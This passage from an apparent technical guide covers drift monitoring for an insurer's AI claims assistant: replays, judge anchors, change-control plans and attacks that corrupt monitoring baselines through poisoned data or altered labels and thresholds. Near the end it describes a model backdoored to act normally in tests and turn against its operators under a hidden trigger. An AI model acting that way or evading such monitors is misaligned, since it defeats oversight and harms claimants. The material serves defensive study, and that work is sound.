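The new version refuses one point more of the spring claims but two points more of the autumn ones, so the assistant accounts for one or two points of the four-point rise, depending on which claims the insurer uses. Breaking the figures down by type of claim gives a clearer answer. Suppose storm claims went from a sixth of the total to a third, and the old version refused 20 per cent of them while the new one refuses 26 per cent. Both refuse 8 per cent of other claims. These rates produce all four figures in the table. Because the rates differ between versions only for storm claims, someone should read the storm claims on which the two versions disagree.

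Rotalinti and colleagues say that working out how much each cause contributes to a decline is an open challenge, even when the causes are known. Their example is a model that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Its warnings lead to earlier treatment, which changes the patients' condition, the tests that doctors order and the link between test results and diagnosis. At the insurer, claimants may learn that the assistant refuses claims without an invoice and start attaching one to every claim. Running the new claims through the old version would then show that the claims had changed, but not that the assistant had caused the change.

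If the replay suggests that the system caused the drift, the insurer can restore one part of the system at a time. It might run the new model with the old instructions, then with the old policy documents, and see which change brings the old answers back.

The last comparison in the table needs care because the overall override rate depends partly on the mix of recommendations. Suppose handlers override 20 per cent of recommendations to refuse and 4 per cent of all others. If the assistant goes from recommending refusal for 10 per cent of claims to 14 per cent, the overall override rate rises from 5.6 to 6.2 per cent, even though handlers treat each type of recommendation as before. If handlers also start overriding only 10 per cent of recommendations to refuse, the overall rate falls to 4.8 per cent. Of every 1,000 claimants, 126 are then refused on the assistant's advice, compared with 112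 if handlers had kept overriding 20 per cent.

However, the claims may differ even when the recommendations are the same. If the extra refusals are badly founded, attentive handlers should override more of them, so a steady override rate of 20 per cent could be a sign of inattention. The insurer can reduce this problem by looking at types of claim for which the replay showed no change in the advice. It could also give handlers a few stored claims with their original recommendations, taking the same precautions as with planted errors. There seems to be little published evidence on how well either approach works.

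Doing all the checks matters more than their order, but some are quicker than others. Rotalinti and colleagues suggest looking for a fall in performance, then for changes in the population or the measurements, and only then for changes in how people label the cases. That order suits a hospital whose labels come from laboratory tests. When a judge model gives the scores, checking the judge early makes more sense, because re-scoring 200 stored recommendations takes minutes and shows whether quality has fallen at all.

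### When the old version is gone

If an insurer rents its model, the supplier may have retired the old version by the time an alarm sounds. The insurer can still run old claims through the current system and compare the results with the stored answers, but it can no longer run new claims through the old version.

It can estimate this from the old refusal rates for each type of claim. In the example, the old version refused 20 per cent of storm claims and 8 per cent of the rest. With storm claims at a third of the total, it would have refused about 20 × 1/3 + 8 × 2/3 = 12 per cent, which matches the figure in the table. The estimate works only if autumn storm claims resemble spring ones. It fails for claims of a kind the old version never handled, and it misses unrecorded changes, such as the compression of photographs.

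The better solution is to prepare before the old version disappears. When the supplier announces a retirement date, the insurer can send a few hundred live claims to both versions and store both sets of answers. It can also keep old copies of everything it controls, including the instructions, the document collection and the software settings. Kong and colleagues describe how Netflix keeps the previous version of its judge's instructions so that it can go back to it. But old instructions will not restore the old behaviour if the model has changed. An insurer that needs to make exact comparisons for years would have to use a model whose weights it can store.

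### Testing the judge with anchors

If a judge model scores the assistant's recommendations and the average falls, the assistant may be giving worse advice, or the supplier may have updated the judge. Li proposes a way to tell these two causes apart while monitoring continues.

It relies on an anchor set, a fixed collection of old answers that people scored before monitoring began. At regular intervals, the monitor picks an anchor at random and has the current judge score it again. Because the anchors never change, only a change in the judge can affect these scores, not a decline in the assistant.

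For each re-scored anchor, let y be the judge's score and h the human score, both between 0 and 1. Li converts the gap between them to the same scale:

g = (y − h + 1)/2.

If the judge agrees with the human, g is 0.5. The baseline q is the average of g over all the anchors when monitoring starts, so a judge that has always been slightly lenient doesn't trigger an alarm. The monitor then bets on changes from q, using the kind of e-process described in the previous section. A bet that the judge has become stricter starts at 1, and each anchor multiplies it by

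1 + λ(q − g),

where λ is the size of the bet. The monitor may choose λ only from earlier results and must keep it small enough that the total can't go negative. A second bet, with the sign reversed, covers the possibility that the judge has become more lenient.

If the judge hasn't changed, g equals q on average, so neither bet is expected to grow. Suppose q is 0.5 and the judge starts scoring every anchor 0.15 lower. Then g falls to 0.425, and with λ = 1 each anchor multiplies the first bet by 1.075. The bet passes 40 after 52 anchors, which takes about 260 ordinary items at one anchor for every five. Real scores vary from anchor to anchor and the monitor has to learn the size of its bets, so detection usually takes longer.

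The alarm level is 2R/α, where R is the number of qualities the judge scores and α is the tolerated chance of ever raising a false alarm. Each quality needs two bets, so there are 2R bets. Without a real change, each bet has at most an α/(2R) chance of ever reaching the alarm level, so the chance that any of them does is at most α. For one quality and α = 5 per cent, the level is 2/0.05 = 40. Li used α = 10 per cent, which gives a level of 100 for five qualities.

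This guarantee assumes that the baseline q is exact, which may not hold in practice. Li treats it as exact because the experiments reuse stored scores for the unchanged judge. A live judge often gives slightly different scores on different runs, so a baseline from a single run will be slightly off, and a bet that runs long enough could turn that small error into a false alarm. Scoring each anchor several times at the start would reduce the risk.

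### The guard window

When the judge becomes stricter, the ordinary monitor may also raise an alarm, because the assistant's scores fall too. Under Li's rule, the verdict is "judge" if the anchor alarm sounds before the ordinary one or no more than W items after it, where W is called the guard window. If the ordinary alarm sounds and no anchor alarm follows within W items, the verdict is "system", which here means the assistant. With W = 300, an insurer that scores 1,000 claims a week would wait about two days after an ordinary alarm before blaming the assistant.

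A wider window delays some verdicts but doesn't weaken the guarantee against blaming an unchanged judge, because that guarantee holds however long the monitor runs. But widening the window doesn't help when the judge and the assistant change together. The verdict is then "judge" by design, because a changed judge's scores are no longer reliable evidence that the assistant has changed. So after a "judge" verdict, the insurer still has to repair or replace the judge and score the recent recommendations again.

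### How well the anchors worked

Li tested the method on 1,498 chatbot answers that people had rated on five qualities, and on 1,498 summaries rated on four. Each run had 1,200 items, and the change came after the first 300. The main setup used 200 anchors and re-scored one anchor for every five items.

In one experiment, Li replaced the judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which was slightly more lenient. The anchors detected the change in all 60 runs on the chatbot answers and in 50 of 60 on the summaries, and the method never attributed the change to the system. Li acknowledges that this second result is less impressive than it sounds, because the ordinary monitor checks only for falling scores and a more lenient judge raises them. Detection depended heavily on the number of anchors. With 50 anchors and one re-score every 20 items, the method caught the change in only four of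 60 runs on each dataset.

A stricter judge is a harder test because it can make a system look worse when it isn't. Li kept the same judge model but told it to reserve the top mark for flawless work and to choose the lower mark when unsure between two. Li did 120 runs on each dataset, and in half of them the system also got worse at the same time.

| Guard window | Chatbot answers: runs with verdict "judge" | Summaries: runs with verdict "judge" |
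|---|---|---|
| 50 items | 91 of 120 | 115 of 120 |
| 150 items | 102 of 120 | 119 of 120 |
| 300 items | 110 of 120 | 120 of 120 |

The method did better on the summaries because the stricter instructions lowered their scores more. But in all these figures, "judge" counts as the correct verdict even when the system had also declined. Of the 110 runs in the last row for chatbot answers, 53 contained a real decline that the verdict didn't reflect.

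The anchors have to reveal a shift in the judge before the ordinary monitor raises an alarm, or the shift will be attributed to the system. With a larger, artificial shift in the judge and the sparse set of 50 anchors, this error occurred in 48 of 60 runs on the chatbot answers, compared with none when Li used 200 anchors and re-scored them more often. Improving the ordinary monitor without adding anchors can therefore make the verdicts less accurate, because the monitor reacts sooner to the judge's distorted scores.

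Common alternatives did less well on the same anchor scores. The rolling z-test raised false alarms on 75 per cent of unchanged streams, and in 16 of 60 runs with a real change it raised the alarm before the change had happened. The Page–Hinkley test mostly missed the switch to the more lenient model. It caught 65 per cent of the changes to the stricter instructions, but Li first had to set its threshold on 60 separate streams without drift. The betting method needed no such streams and caught 97 per cent of these changes, with false alarms on 3 per cent of unchanged streams.

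The main set-up cost about 64 per cent as much as having the expensive judge score every item. A cheap judge scored everything for 12.5 per cent, the expensive judge scored a 30 per cent sample, and the anchors added 20 per cent. The wider guard window that gave 110 correct verdicts raised the cost to between 68 and 71 per cent. A version costing 21 per cent missed most real declines in the system. These savings hardly matter to an insurer, because at Li's prices the expensive judge scores 1,000 short answers for about $1.56. Claim files are longer, but paying reviewers to mark 200 anchors, which Li's figures leave out, would probably still cost far more than the judge's scoring.

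### When the people's standards change

Anchors are useful only while their human scores remain correct. Suppose the ombudsman rules in June that an insurer must quote the policy wording whenever it refuses a claim. A terse refusal that reviewers scored 0.9 in May may now deserve 0.5.

If the judge doesn't change, it still gives that refusal 0.9, which matches the stored human score, so the anchors raise no alarm even though the judge is out of date. If the insurer instead updates the judge's instructions to reflect the ruling, the judge gives 0.5 and the anchors raise an alarm, even though the judge is now right. Li's guarantee holds in both cases because it covers only whether the judge has changed, not whether it has become worse. Li recognises that anchors go stale and recommends having people relabel them periodically.

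Today's reviewers should therefore score some of the old recommendations as well, without seeing the earlier marks or knowing which items are old.

| Today's judge on old recommendations | Today's reviewers on old recommendations | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Same scores | Same scores | The scale hasn't moved, so a fall in recent scores is real |
| Different | Same | The judge changed |
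| Same | Different | The reviewers or their standards changed, and the judge may be out of date |
| Different | Different, in the same direction | Standards changed and the judge followed |

Re-scoring even a small set of anchors can be informative. If reviewers re-score 100 anchors and change ten marks, nine of them downwards, chance would produce a split that uneven only about 2 per cent of the time.

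A change in reviewers' scores can reflect a mistake or a new standard. Rotalinti and colleagues list expert bias, differences in judgement and lack of concentration among the reasons labels shift unintentionally. The pattern of changes helps to distinguish a mistake from a new standard. If scores fall only for refusals that don't quote the policy, the ombudsman's ruling is the likely cause. If they fall for everything in the month when two new reviewers joined, the insurer should have the old and new reviewers score the same files separately before it blames the assistant.

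Kong and colleagues explain that when Netflix's experts revise the rating guidelines, the human raters use the new version and the company tunes its automated judges to match. This keeps the two consistent, but no one can tell from their agreement whether the guidelines have become too lenient. Scores from before and after a revision also aren't directly comparable. Scoring the same anchors under both sets of guidelines shows how much of the difference comes from the revision. The old human scores should stay on file beside the new ones, because overwriting them would remove the only evidence that the standard had changed.

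### When to revise the baseline

After finding the cause, one must still decide whether to change the baseline. Suppose the insurer introduces an exclusion for slow leaks, and the proper refusal rate rises from 10 to 12 per cent. The weekly control chart described earlier has an upper limit of about 12.8 per cent, so it will now raise an alarm roughly one week in five. Those ten or so needless alarms a year would make a further, unjustified rise hard to notice.

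A rolling baseline stops the alarms automatically once it covers only weeks with the new exclusion, but it would also stop them if the rise had come from a faulty model update. Any change that outlasts the window becomes part of the baseline, whether or not anyone has reviewed it, and someone with bad intentions can shift the baseline step by step. A frozen baseline changes only when someone revises it, so slow decline stays visible, but justified changes also keep setting off alarms.

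The rolling and frozen comparisons work well together. If only the rolling comparison raises an alarm, the rate has shifted recently but may still be close to where it started, as when a repair brings it back down. If only the frozen one does, either the change was slow or it happened some time ago without anyone approving it. A third figure, the current approved baseline, lets the insurer accept justified changes. It changes only when a named person decides to change it and records the reason.

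A revision should change the baseline only by the amount the known cause explains. If the baseline refusal rate is 10 per cent, and refusals rise from 100 to 120 per 1,000 claims, reviewers may find that only 14 of the 20 extra refusals correctly apply the new exclusion. The approved baseline then becomes 11.4 per cent, and the other six refusals remain unexplained. Every report continues to show the original 10 per cent next to the new figure.

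Rotalinti and colleagues list four things to consider when drift appears: its speed, size, cause and impact. Speed affects how quickly someone must respond. They describe gradual drift as change over perhaps five to ten years, and abrupt drift as change within days or weeks. That scale suits a slow demographic shift in a hospital's patients better than an assistant whose supplier can replace the model overnight. The insurer should also treat the earlier example of refusals rising by half a point a month as gradual.

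The size of a shift has no universal unit, but it can be measured as a fall in accuracy, a calibration error or the number of people who would be treated differently. For the insurer, the number of households wrongly refused is probably the most useful measure. The remedy depends on the cause, since a new exclusion requires a new baseline and a faulty update needs to be repaired. Impact includes legal and ethical effects as well as direct harm, so a shift that barely changes the overall refusal rate may still matter if it mainly affects disabled claimants.

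Putting these together, Rotalinti and colleagues would respond to a sudden, large drift in a diagnostic system with urgent investigation and possibly suspension, and to a slow, small one with closer monitoring and planned recalibration. They add that an unexpected improvement also deserves scrutiny. This is sensible, since an insurer whose assistant suddenly agrees with its reviewers on every claim should suspect that the answers have leaked. The four considerations aren't enough to produce a decision, because they don't specify how to weigh a large but slow drift against a small but sudden one.

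### Change plans agreed in advance

Medical-device regulators can approve certain changes before the manufacturer makes them, through a predetermined change control plan. The plan lists the intended changes to a product's software and the tests each must pass. Once a regulator has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

In August 2026, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) set out common principles in *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, which divides a plan into three parts. The description of changes states what will change and why, within the product's original purpose. The change plan gives the test data, methods and acceptance criteria, which should be quantitative, statistically sound, appropriate to the risk and clinically meaningful. It must also ensure that a change that fails its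 criteria doesn't go ahead. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together.

Fixing the criteria in advance matters because people find reasons to accept a result once they have seen it. A manager who has already paid for an upgrade may accept a two-point fall in accuracy, though a month earlier the same manager would have set the limit at one point.

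IMDRF suggests comparing the software after each individual change with the software before any change. This keeps the reference point fixed, but it can miss losses that add up. Five changes that each lower performance by one point would all pass a two-point limit, but together they could lower it by five. IMDRF therefore also asks for the cumulative effect of all the changes to be assessed "where possible", and for continued monitoring of cumulative changes. An insurer should treat the cumulative assessment as compulsory.

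The U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs § 360e–4* has provided a legal basis for these plans since December 2022. It contains something close to a frozen baseline. Manufacturers bring many devices to the American market by showing that they are substantially equivalent to an existing device, called the predicate. Under the statute, only the version that the regulator cleared or approved before any changes made under a plan can serve as the predicate. Otherwise, a manufacturer could change a device step by step and then use the result as the standard for the next one.

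The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) applies the same three-part structure to devices with AI. Changing the plan is harder than making a change under it. IMDRF expects a revised plan will usually need fresh authorisation, though some countries may allow minor edits. RAPS (2024) reported that the FDA may require a new submission that also summarises the changes the manufacturer has already made under the old plan. This lets the FDA see all the changes together, although it doesn't intend to reassess whether the original plan was adequate.

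Under such a plan, the manufacturer runs the tests. Hospitals may later provide independent evidence, but not soon. *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026) reports that the FDA has hired the safety organisation ECRI to build a national system for monitoring clinical AI. Hospital recruitment is due to run until March 2027.

None of these rules applies to home-insurance claims, but an insurer could write a similar plan for its assistant. The plan might allow updates to the model and the instructions if no more than 2 per cent of previously correct recommendations become wrong, no refusal cites a repealed exclusion, and accuracy stays within two points of the original version. Any other update would go to a committee. The plan can't prevent a supplier from changing the model without notice, so the insurer would have to run the same tests after such a change and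 be ready to stop using the assistant if it failed them.

### How small revisions add up

If the insurer accepted any update that lowered accuracy by no more than one point from the last approved version, eight updates could take the assistant from 92 to 84 per cent without breaking the rule. Researchers who study drug trials call this "bio-creep". If each new drug only has to be nearly as good as the last, a series of successful trials can end with a drug much worse than the first.

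In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated this for software that classifies patients. They measured sensitivity, the share of ill patients the software identifies, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears. A new version was acceptable if it was no more than five percentage points worse on either measure and better on at least one.

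In one simulation, each proposed version lost 2.5 points on one measure and gained 1.25 on the other, with the losing measure alternating from one version to the next. Each update looked like a reasonable trade-off on its own, but after two of them, both measures were 1.25 points lower. In another simulation, the proposals improved for 15 rounds and then alternated between getting worse and getting better. Feng's group ran each simulation 50 times.

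| What a new version is compared with | Final sensitivity, proposals slowly worsen | Final sensitivity, proposals improve, then fall and rise |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, as no updates are allowed | 0.788 | 0.697 |
| The last approved version | 0.715 | 0.801 |
| The first version | 0.779 | 0.749 |
| Every approved version | 0.778 | 0.799 |

Comparing each update only with the last approved version allowed about nine harmful updates on average, and the software ended up missing 73 more of every 1,000 ill patients than the original did. Comparing only with the first version prevented most of this decline. But in the second simulation it allowed later gains to be lost, because an update could be much worse than the best version so far and still be better than the weak original. Comparing with every approved version avoided both problems.

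The stricter policy approves good updates more slowly. In a simulation where every proposal was a large improvement, it reached almost the same final sensitivity as comparing with the last version, but its average sensitivity along the way was 0.753 instead of 0.771. That seems a reasonable tradeoff for software that might otherwise lose seven points without anyone noticing.

The main results also assume that the patient population stays the same. When Feng and colleagues let the ranking of the versions change over time, the stricter policy ended with a sensitivity of 0.633, compared with 0.773 for making no updates. A version could look better during the test and turn out worse later. The follow-up paper *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) confirms that the earlier safeguards control errors only if the data come from the same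 distribution throughout.

The policy also requires access to old versions, since it tests them and new versions on the same fresh cases. An insurer whose supplier retires models can't do this, but it can keep each approved version's answers to the fixed reference set and compare every update with the first version and the best one. Fresh claims still need separate review, because the insurer has no answers to them from the retired versions.

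Revised thresholds can hide decline in the same way as revised versions. If the insurer raises its acceptable refusal rate by one percentage point five times, each change looks minor, but together they allow 50 more refusals per 1,000 claims. In practice, a repair may recover only part of the loss, although a diagram by Rotalinti and colleagues shows drift returning to zero after each intervention. If monitoring restarts from zero after a partial repair, it no longer shows the remaining loss.

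The insurer can prevent this by limiting the total change since the original baseline as well as the change at each step. A revision that would exceed the total limit should go to someone senior who sees all the earlier revisions and the reasons for them. Feng and colleagues suggest that experts carry out a comprehensive analysis every couple of years, with automatic approvals in between. At the insurer, that analysis could start from the original 10 per cent refusal rate and require a documented reason for every percentage point added since.

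## How a baseline can be corrupted, and how it is protected

A limit on total change works well against honest mistakes and small concessions, but less well against baseline corruption, which means deliberately altering the baseline so that bad recommendations look normal or good ones look wrong. A supplier might do this so that its assistant keeps passing the insurer's tests, the manager who chose the assistant might do it to get a year without alarms, and a fraud ring might do it to make its claims look ordinary.

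### Altering old records and adding new cases

An attacker's options depend mainly on what they can access. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) studies attacks on detectors that keep learning from new data. It distinguishes "write" permission, which allows someone to alter stored data, from "append" permission, which only allows them to add more.

At the insurer, a database administrator has write access, as does a hacker who has stolen the administrator's password. Every claimant has append access, because each new claim enters the live statistics. A repair firm that submits hundreds of claims a year can add much more data. Handlers fall between write and append access, since they can't rewrite old labels but their decisions may become new ones. Passwords and signatures protect against the administrator and the hacker, but they don't stop false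 claims submitted through the ordinary form.

Kloft and Laskov assume that the attacker knows how the detector works and what its current baseline is. This follows Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule in cryptography that security must not depend on keeping the design secret. The assumption seems reasonable for an insurer, whose staff know the thresholds and whose claimants learn something from every reply. The rule still allows secrets that are easy to replace, such as which reference cases next month's replay will use.

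Someone with write access could alter any part of the baseline, with either of two aims.

| What someone alters | How bad advice comes to look normal | How good advice comes to look wrong | Main defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference cases | The flat-roof claims disappear from the set | Copies of one borderline claim exaggerate ordinary variation | A signed list of cases, with a count for each stratum |
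| Labels | "Refuse" replaces "pay" on claims the assistant now wrongly refuses | "Refuse" replaces "pay" on claims it rightly pays | Blind review of a sample of old files |
| Thresholds | Real drift no longer reaches the alarm level | Ordinary variation reaches it | Approval by someone whose work the alarms don't judge |
| Judge model | Laxer instructions hide a decline | Stricter instructions suggest a decline that hasn't happened | Anchors that the judge's operators can't edit |
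| Logs | Overrides vanish, or an update appears to come after the shift it caused | Invented overrides suggest that handlers distrust the assistant | A copy in a separate system that accepts additions but no edits |

Changing a few labels can hide a large drop in accuracy. Suppose the assistant is right on 180 of the 200 reference claims, and a faulty update makes it refuse 20 valid claims that it used to pay. Its accuracy falls from 90 to 80 per cent. If someone changes the labels on those 20 claims from "pay" to "refuse", its measured accuracy returns to 90 per cent. When the supplier repairs the assistant, it will pay the 20 claims again, and the altered labels will make its accuracy appear to fall to 80 per cent.

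Changing a threshold is even easier. In the 200-case replay described earlier, an alarm set at 27 changed recommendations has about a 98 per cent chance of catching an update that reverses 20 of the assistant's usual answers. Raising the threshold to 45 would cut that chance to about 1 per cent, and the only trace would be one number in a settings file.

### Alarms that nobody answers

An attacker who can't hide bad advice may still be able to send junk data that causes false alarms until the operator switches the detector off. Kloft and Laskov mention these "red herring" attacks but leave them out of their analysis.

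Suppose drift occurs in one month out of 20 and the alarm always catches it. With a false alarm rate of 5 per cent, about half of all alarms are real. If someone causes false alarms in half of the months without drift, fewer than one alarm in ten is real. Staff who have investigated nine false alarms may well not investigate the tenth. That would be a reasonable judgement from experience, so telling them to be more vigilant probably won't help much.

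The harm is greater when a system retrains itself after each alarm. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (Korycki and Krawczyk, 2020) describes how false data can affect such systems. When the real data is stable, false data can make the system adapt to a change that never happened. During a real change, it can contradict the genuine data, so that the system adapts slowly or not at all. It can also take up the time of experts who label the most informative cases, because false cases look new and therefore informative.

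Korycki and Krawczyk tested this on 12 data streams. In one experiment they gave between 5 and 25 per cent of the cases a wrong label, chosen at random. In another they inserted between 10 and 100 groups of 250 invented cases that formed a consistent pattern, as a genuine change would. They compared five standard drift detectors by the accuracy of a classifier that retrained whenever the detector signalled drift. As the share of wrong labels rose, accuracy fell with all five, in many streams almost to the level of guessing. With the researchers' own detector, which gives suspicious cases less weight, accuracy did not fall sharply even at 25 per cent. But they generated the false data by a fixed procedure, so the experiments don't show how well the new detector would work against an attacker who knew its design.

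The insurer can protect against wasted reviews by choosing 50 claims a week at random. Someone who supplies 5 per cent of all claims will then take up only two or three of those reviews. If the insurer sent its reviewers the most unusual claims instead, anyone could fill the reviewers' week by submitting strange ones.

*Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) shows that attacks designed for malware classifiers work differently on the drift detectors used alongside them. A drift detector may therefore be vulnerable even when the model it monitors resists manipulation, so an organisation has to test the two separately.

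### How far new cases can move an average

Kloft and Laskov worked out exactly how much an attacker can achieve against one simple kind of detector by adding cases. The detector describes each case by a set of numbers, such as claim size and house age, and stores the average of all cases as a point. A new case sets off the alarm if it lies further from that point than a fixed distance, called the radius. Any other case counts as normal and becomes part of the average. To get the detector to accept a case that currently lies outside the radius, the attacker must first move the average towards it.

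An accepted case lies at most one radius from the average. If the average includes N cases, adding this one can therefore move it by at most 1/N of a radius. Suppose the detector starts with n honest cases, keeps everything, and receives all its new cases from the attacker. After i new cases, the total shift D, measured in radii, is at most

1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + i) ≤ ln(1 + i/n).

To achieve a shift of D, the attacker therefore needs at least

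i = n(e^D − 1)

cases. The number grows exponentially with D, because each new case counts for less as the history gets longer. Nelson and Joseph had already found this exponential growth in 2006.

A detector that keeps only a fixed number of cases is much easier to corrupt. In the version that Kloft and Laskov analyse most fully, each new case replaces one that lies exactly at the current average. The divisor then stays at n, so each case can move the average by 1/n of a radius and the attacker needs only nD cases. With n = 1,000 and D = 2, the attacker needs 2,000 cases, compared with about 6,389 when the detector keeps its full history.

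Most rolling baselines drop their oldest case instead, which makes them easier to corrupt. Each false case replaces a genuine one from the original average, and in the same example as few as about 1,160 cases would be enough. A larger window gives proportionally more protection but takes longer to reflect real changes.

The result is very different if most new cases are honest. Let the attacker supply a share ν of them. Each false case pushes the average outwards by 1/n of a radius, and each honest one pulls it back by D/n on average. The two effects balance when ν = (1 − ν)D, so the expected shift never exceeds

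ν/(1 − ν).

An attacker who supplies 5 per cent of new cases can move the average by at most 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053 radii, however long the attack lasts. To move it by two radii, the attacker would have to supply at least two-thirds of all new cases.

This limit depends on the honest cases being independent and keeping the same distribution, centred on the original average. It also depends on the detector accepting all of them, even after the average has moved. In practice, the detector would reject some honest cases because they fell outside the radius. The attacker's share of the accepted cases would then rise, and the average would move faster.

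Kloft and Laskov therefore add a safeguard. If the detector starts rejecting more than a share α of honest cases, the organisation stops updating the average and returns to a safe earlier version. The limit on the expected shift becomes

(ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α)).

With ν at 5 per cent and α at 0.5 per cent, this is about 0.058 radii, hardly more than before. But the organisation has to measure α on cases it knows are legitimate, and keep the attacker from accessing them.

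### Testing the limits on web traffic

The limits held up well when Kloft and Laskov tested them on 2,950 real requests to a research institute's web server and 20 kinds of malicious request. When the attacker supplied all the new data, even a more complicated rule for dropping old cases gave little protection. The attacker needed to replace at most 35 per cent of the 250 original cases to make the detector accept the malicious request.

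An attacker who controlled only part of the traffic needed between 5.5 and 15.2 per cent of it, depending on the malicious request. For one request, the predicted threshold was 15.2 per cent, and in a simulation the attack failed at 14 per cent and succeeded at 16.

These shares are low because the malicious requests lay less than a fifth of a radius outside the boundary. A limit of 0.053 radii leaves a wide margin when the attacker needs to move the average by two radii, but here it would only just have been enough. To judge whether a given share is safe, an organisation needs to know how close the harmful cases are to the normal ones.

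### What this means for recommendations

An insurer that tracks refusals also uses an average, counting each refusal as 1 and every other claim as 0. If 10 per cent of honest claims are refused, someone who supplies 5 per cent of all claims, all of them false and correctly refused, can raise the overall rate to 0.95 × 10 + 5 = 14.5 per cent. A radius that accepts refusals must be at least 0.9, the distance from 1 to the average of 0.1. The shift of 4.5 percentage points is therefore at most 0.05 radii, but it raises the refusal rate by almost half. If a rolling baseline absorbed that rise and the false claims then stopped, the assistant could wrongly refuse 45 more honest claimants in every 1,000 without exceeding the baseline.

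The share also has to be small within each stratum. An insurer with 50,000 claims a year might receive 250 for flat roofs. Someone who added 250 false flat-roof claims would supply only 0.5 per cent of all claims but half of those for flat roofs, so the limit for that stratum would be a whole radius. The insurer should check the largest sources of claims separately in each stratum, and use a longer history for small strata.

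The assumption that honest cases keep the same distribution is the hardest to transfer. Claims change with the weather and the policy wording, so a shift in the average isn't proof of interference. Frozen reference cases avoid much of this problem because new claims enter the set only if someone chooses them. An attacker who can only submit claims can't change the result of replaying old ones.

### Two experiments on a water plant

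Attackers can also introduce false data so slowly that no single step looks unusual. In *Antidote*, Rubinstein and colleagues (2009) studied this "boiling frog" attack on a detector that learned what normal internet traffic looked like. The false data had much less effect on a second detector they built using robust statistics, which limit the influence of extreme values.

Two later studies using data from a scaled-down water-treatment plant in Singapore seem to contradict each other. The plant records tank levels, flows and the states of pumps and valves. In both studies, a neural network learned to reconstruct normal readings, and an alarm sounded when actual readings differed too much from the reconstruction. The network retrained regularly on readings that hadn't raised an alarm. The attacker controlled one sensor and wanted a false water level to pass as normal, so that a tank would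 overflow or run dry.

In *Can't Boil This Frog*, Kravchik and Shabtai (2020) found the detector very resistant. They tried to make it accept ten attacks recorded at the plant, and failed with all ten at full size. When they limited the false readings to smaller values, four attacks succeeded. Adding two related sensors to the model stopped three of them. The fourth was so small that it had never reached the alarm threshold, and lowering the threshold from 0.2 to 0.1 stopped it too.

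A year later, Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2021) reported in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* that gradual poisoning did work. They simulated seven attacks on the same plant. The simpler of their two methods succeeded with all seven when the network processed two readings at a time, and with six when it processed 10, 20 or 30.

Much of the difference probably comes from how far the false readings were from normal ones. In the first study, most were well outside anything the network had seen. In one attack, the water level reached 1.8 on a scale where the highest normal value was 1. In the second study, the researchers altered normal readings and kept the changes within a bounded range, so the network had to accept a plausible water level at the wrong moment, a smaller step than accepting an impossible one. Experiments with artificial signals in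 both papers support this explanation, because false values within the usual range were more easily accepted than values above it.

But the range of the readings can't explain everything. Two of the attacks that extra sensors had stopped in 2020 succeeded in 2021 against a network with the same four sensors. The researchers had also changed how they simulated the attacks and retrained the network, and they didn't test these changes one at a time in either paper.

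In both studies, the attacker had complete knowledge of the network and its retraining schedule, and neither study took place at a working plant. In many of the 2021 tests on artificial signals, the attacker also needed several times as much false data as the original training set contained. Normal changes at a real plant might undo the attacker's work before it was finished.

The experiments suggest that a few absurd recommendations are less dangerous to an insurer than many plausible ones. A £50,000 claim will stand out in a stratum where nobody has ever claimed more than £5,000, but an extra 3 per cent of refusals may go unnoticed among storm claims, where refusals are already common.

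Kravchik and colleagues also tested defences. Lowering the threshold made the attacks harder or impossible, and on this dataset it could go as low as 0.05 without causing false alarms. Using longer sequences of readings also helped, and lowered the network's overall detection score by only 2 to 4 per cent.

Running two detectors at once worked especially well on artificial signals. The detector that checked two readings at a time accepted a medium-sized attack after eight false samples, and the one that checked 22 accepted it after five. When the attacker had to satisfy both, it took 62 false samples, which supports the earlier advice to combine detectors. Hinder and colleagues add that the changes they designed to escape particular detectors may be numerically unstable, which could make them hard to sustain in noisy live data.

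### When the baseline was wrong from the start

All these defences compare the present with an earlier state that someone believes was sound. If the assistant was already compromised when the insurer recorded the baseline, its later recommendations will match that baseline.

*AI Decision Support Systems* (Rosen and Anderson-Samways) describes two ways to corrupt a military system that recommends targets. An enemy could corrupt the training data so that the model learns subtly wrong behaviour from the beginning. Someone could also tamper with the model so that it behaves normally in tests and acts against its operators only under a particular condition. The memo cites research suggesting that such hidden behaviour can survive standard safety measures, including tests in which people deliberately try to provoke it.

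Replay can't find this kind of fault unless a reference case meets the condition. Suppose the assistant gives bad advice on one claim in 1,000, and these claims share a feature that only the attacker knows about. The 200 reference claims might not include any of them. A blind review of 50 random claims a week would include two or three in a year, and reviewers might take each for an isolated mistake. The insurer has a better chance of finding the fault if it records the reason for every error and looks for features that the wrong recommendations share.

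Corruption in the documents is easier to check for. If the assistant's copy of the policy contained a repealed exclusion on the day the assistant went live, the baseline includes the wrongful refusals that followed. When someone corrects the document, refusals will fall, and the monitor may report the fall as drift. The insurer can avoid this by checking every document against the signed original before it starts recording the baseline.

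It should also test the first set of recommendations against judgements the assistant could not have influenced, such as the decisions handlers made during silent deployment or labels from reviewers who hadn't seen the advice. A model from another supplier can help find cases worth reading, although two models may share a fault if they learned from similar data.

If the insurer later discovers a compromise, it needs to know which records predate it. Suppose an intruder gained access in March and the insurer recorded its baseline in May. The recommendations and metric values from May are unreliable, but claim files from before March may be usable once reviewers relabel them. The insurer can rely on those files only if it kept backups that the intruder couldn't reach. Rosen and Anderson-Samways recommend readable reasoning traces and logs that make a system's outputs auditable. These would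 help with an investigation, but the memo recommends them as policy and doesn't test them.

### Which defences have evidence behind them

No single defence covers every kind of attacker, and the evidence for them is uneven.

| Defence | What gets past it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Signed versions | Errors present at signing; anyone who has the key | Established in software security, but only advice for drift baselines |
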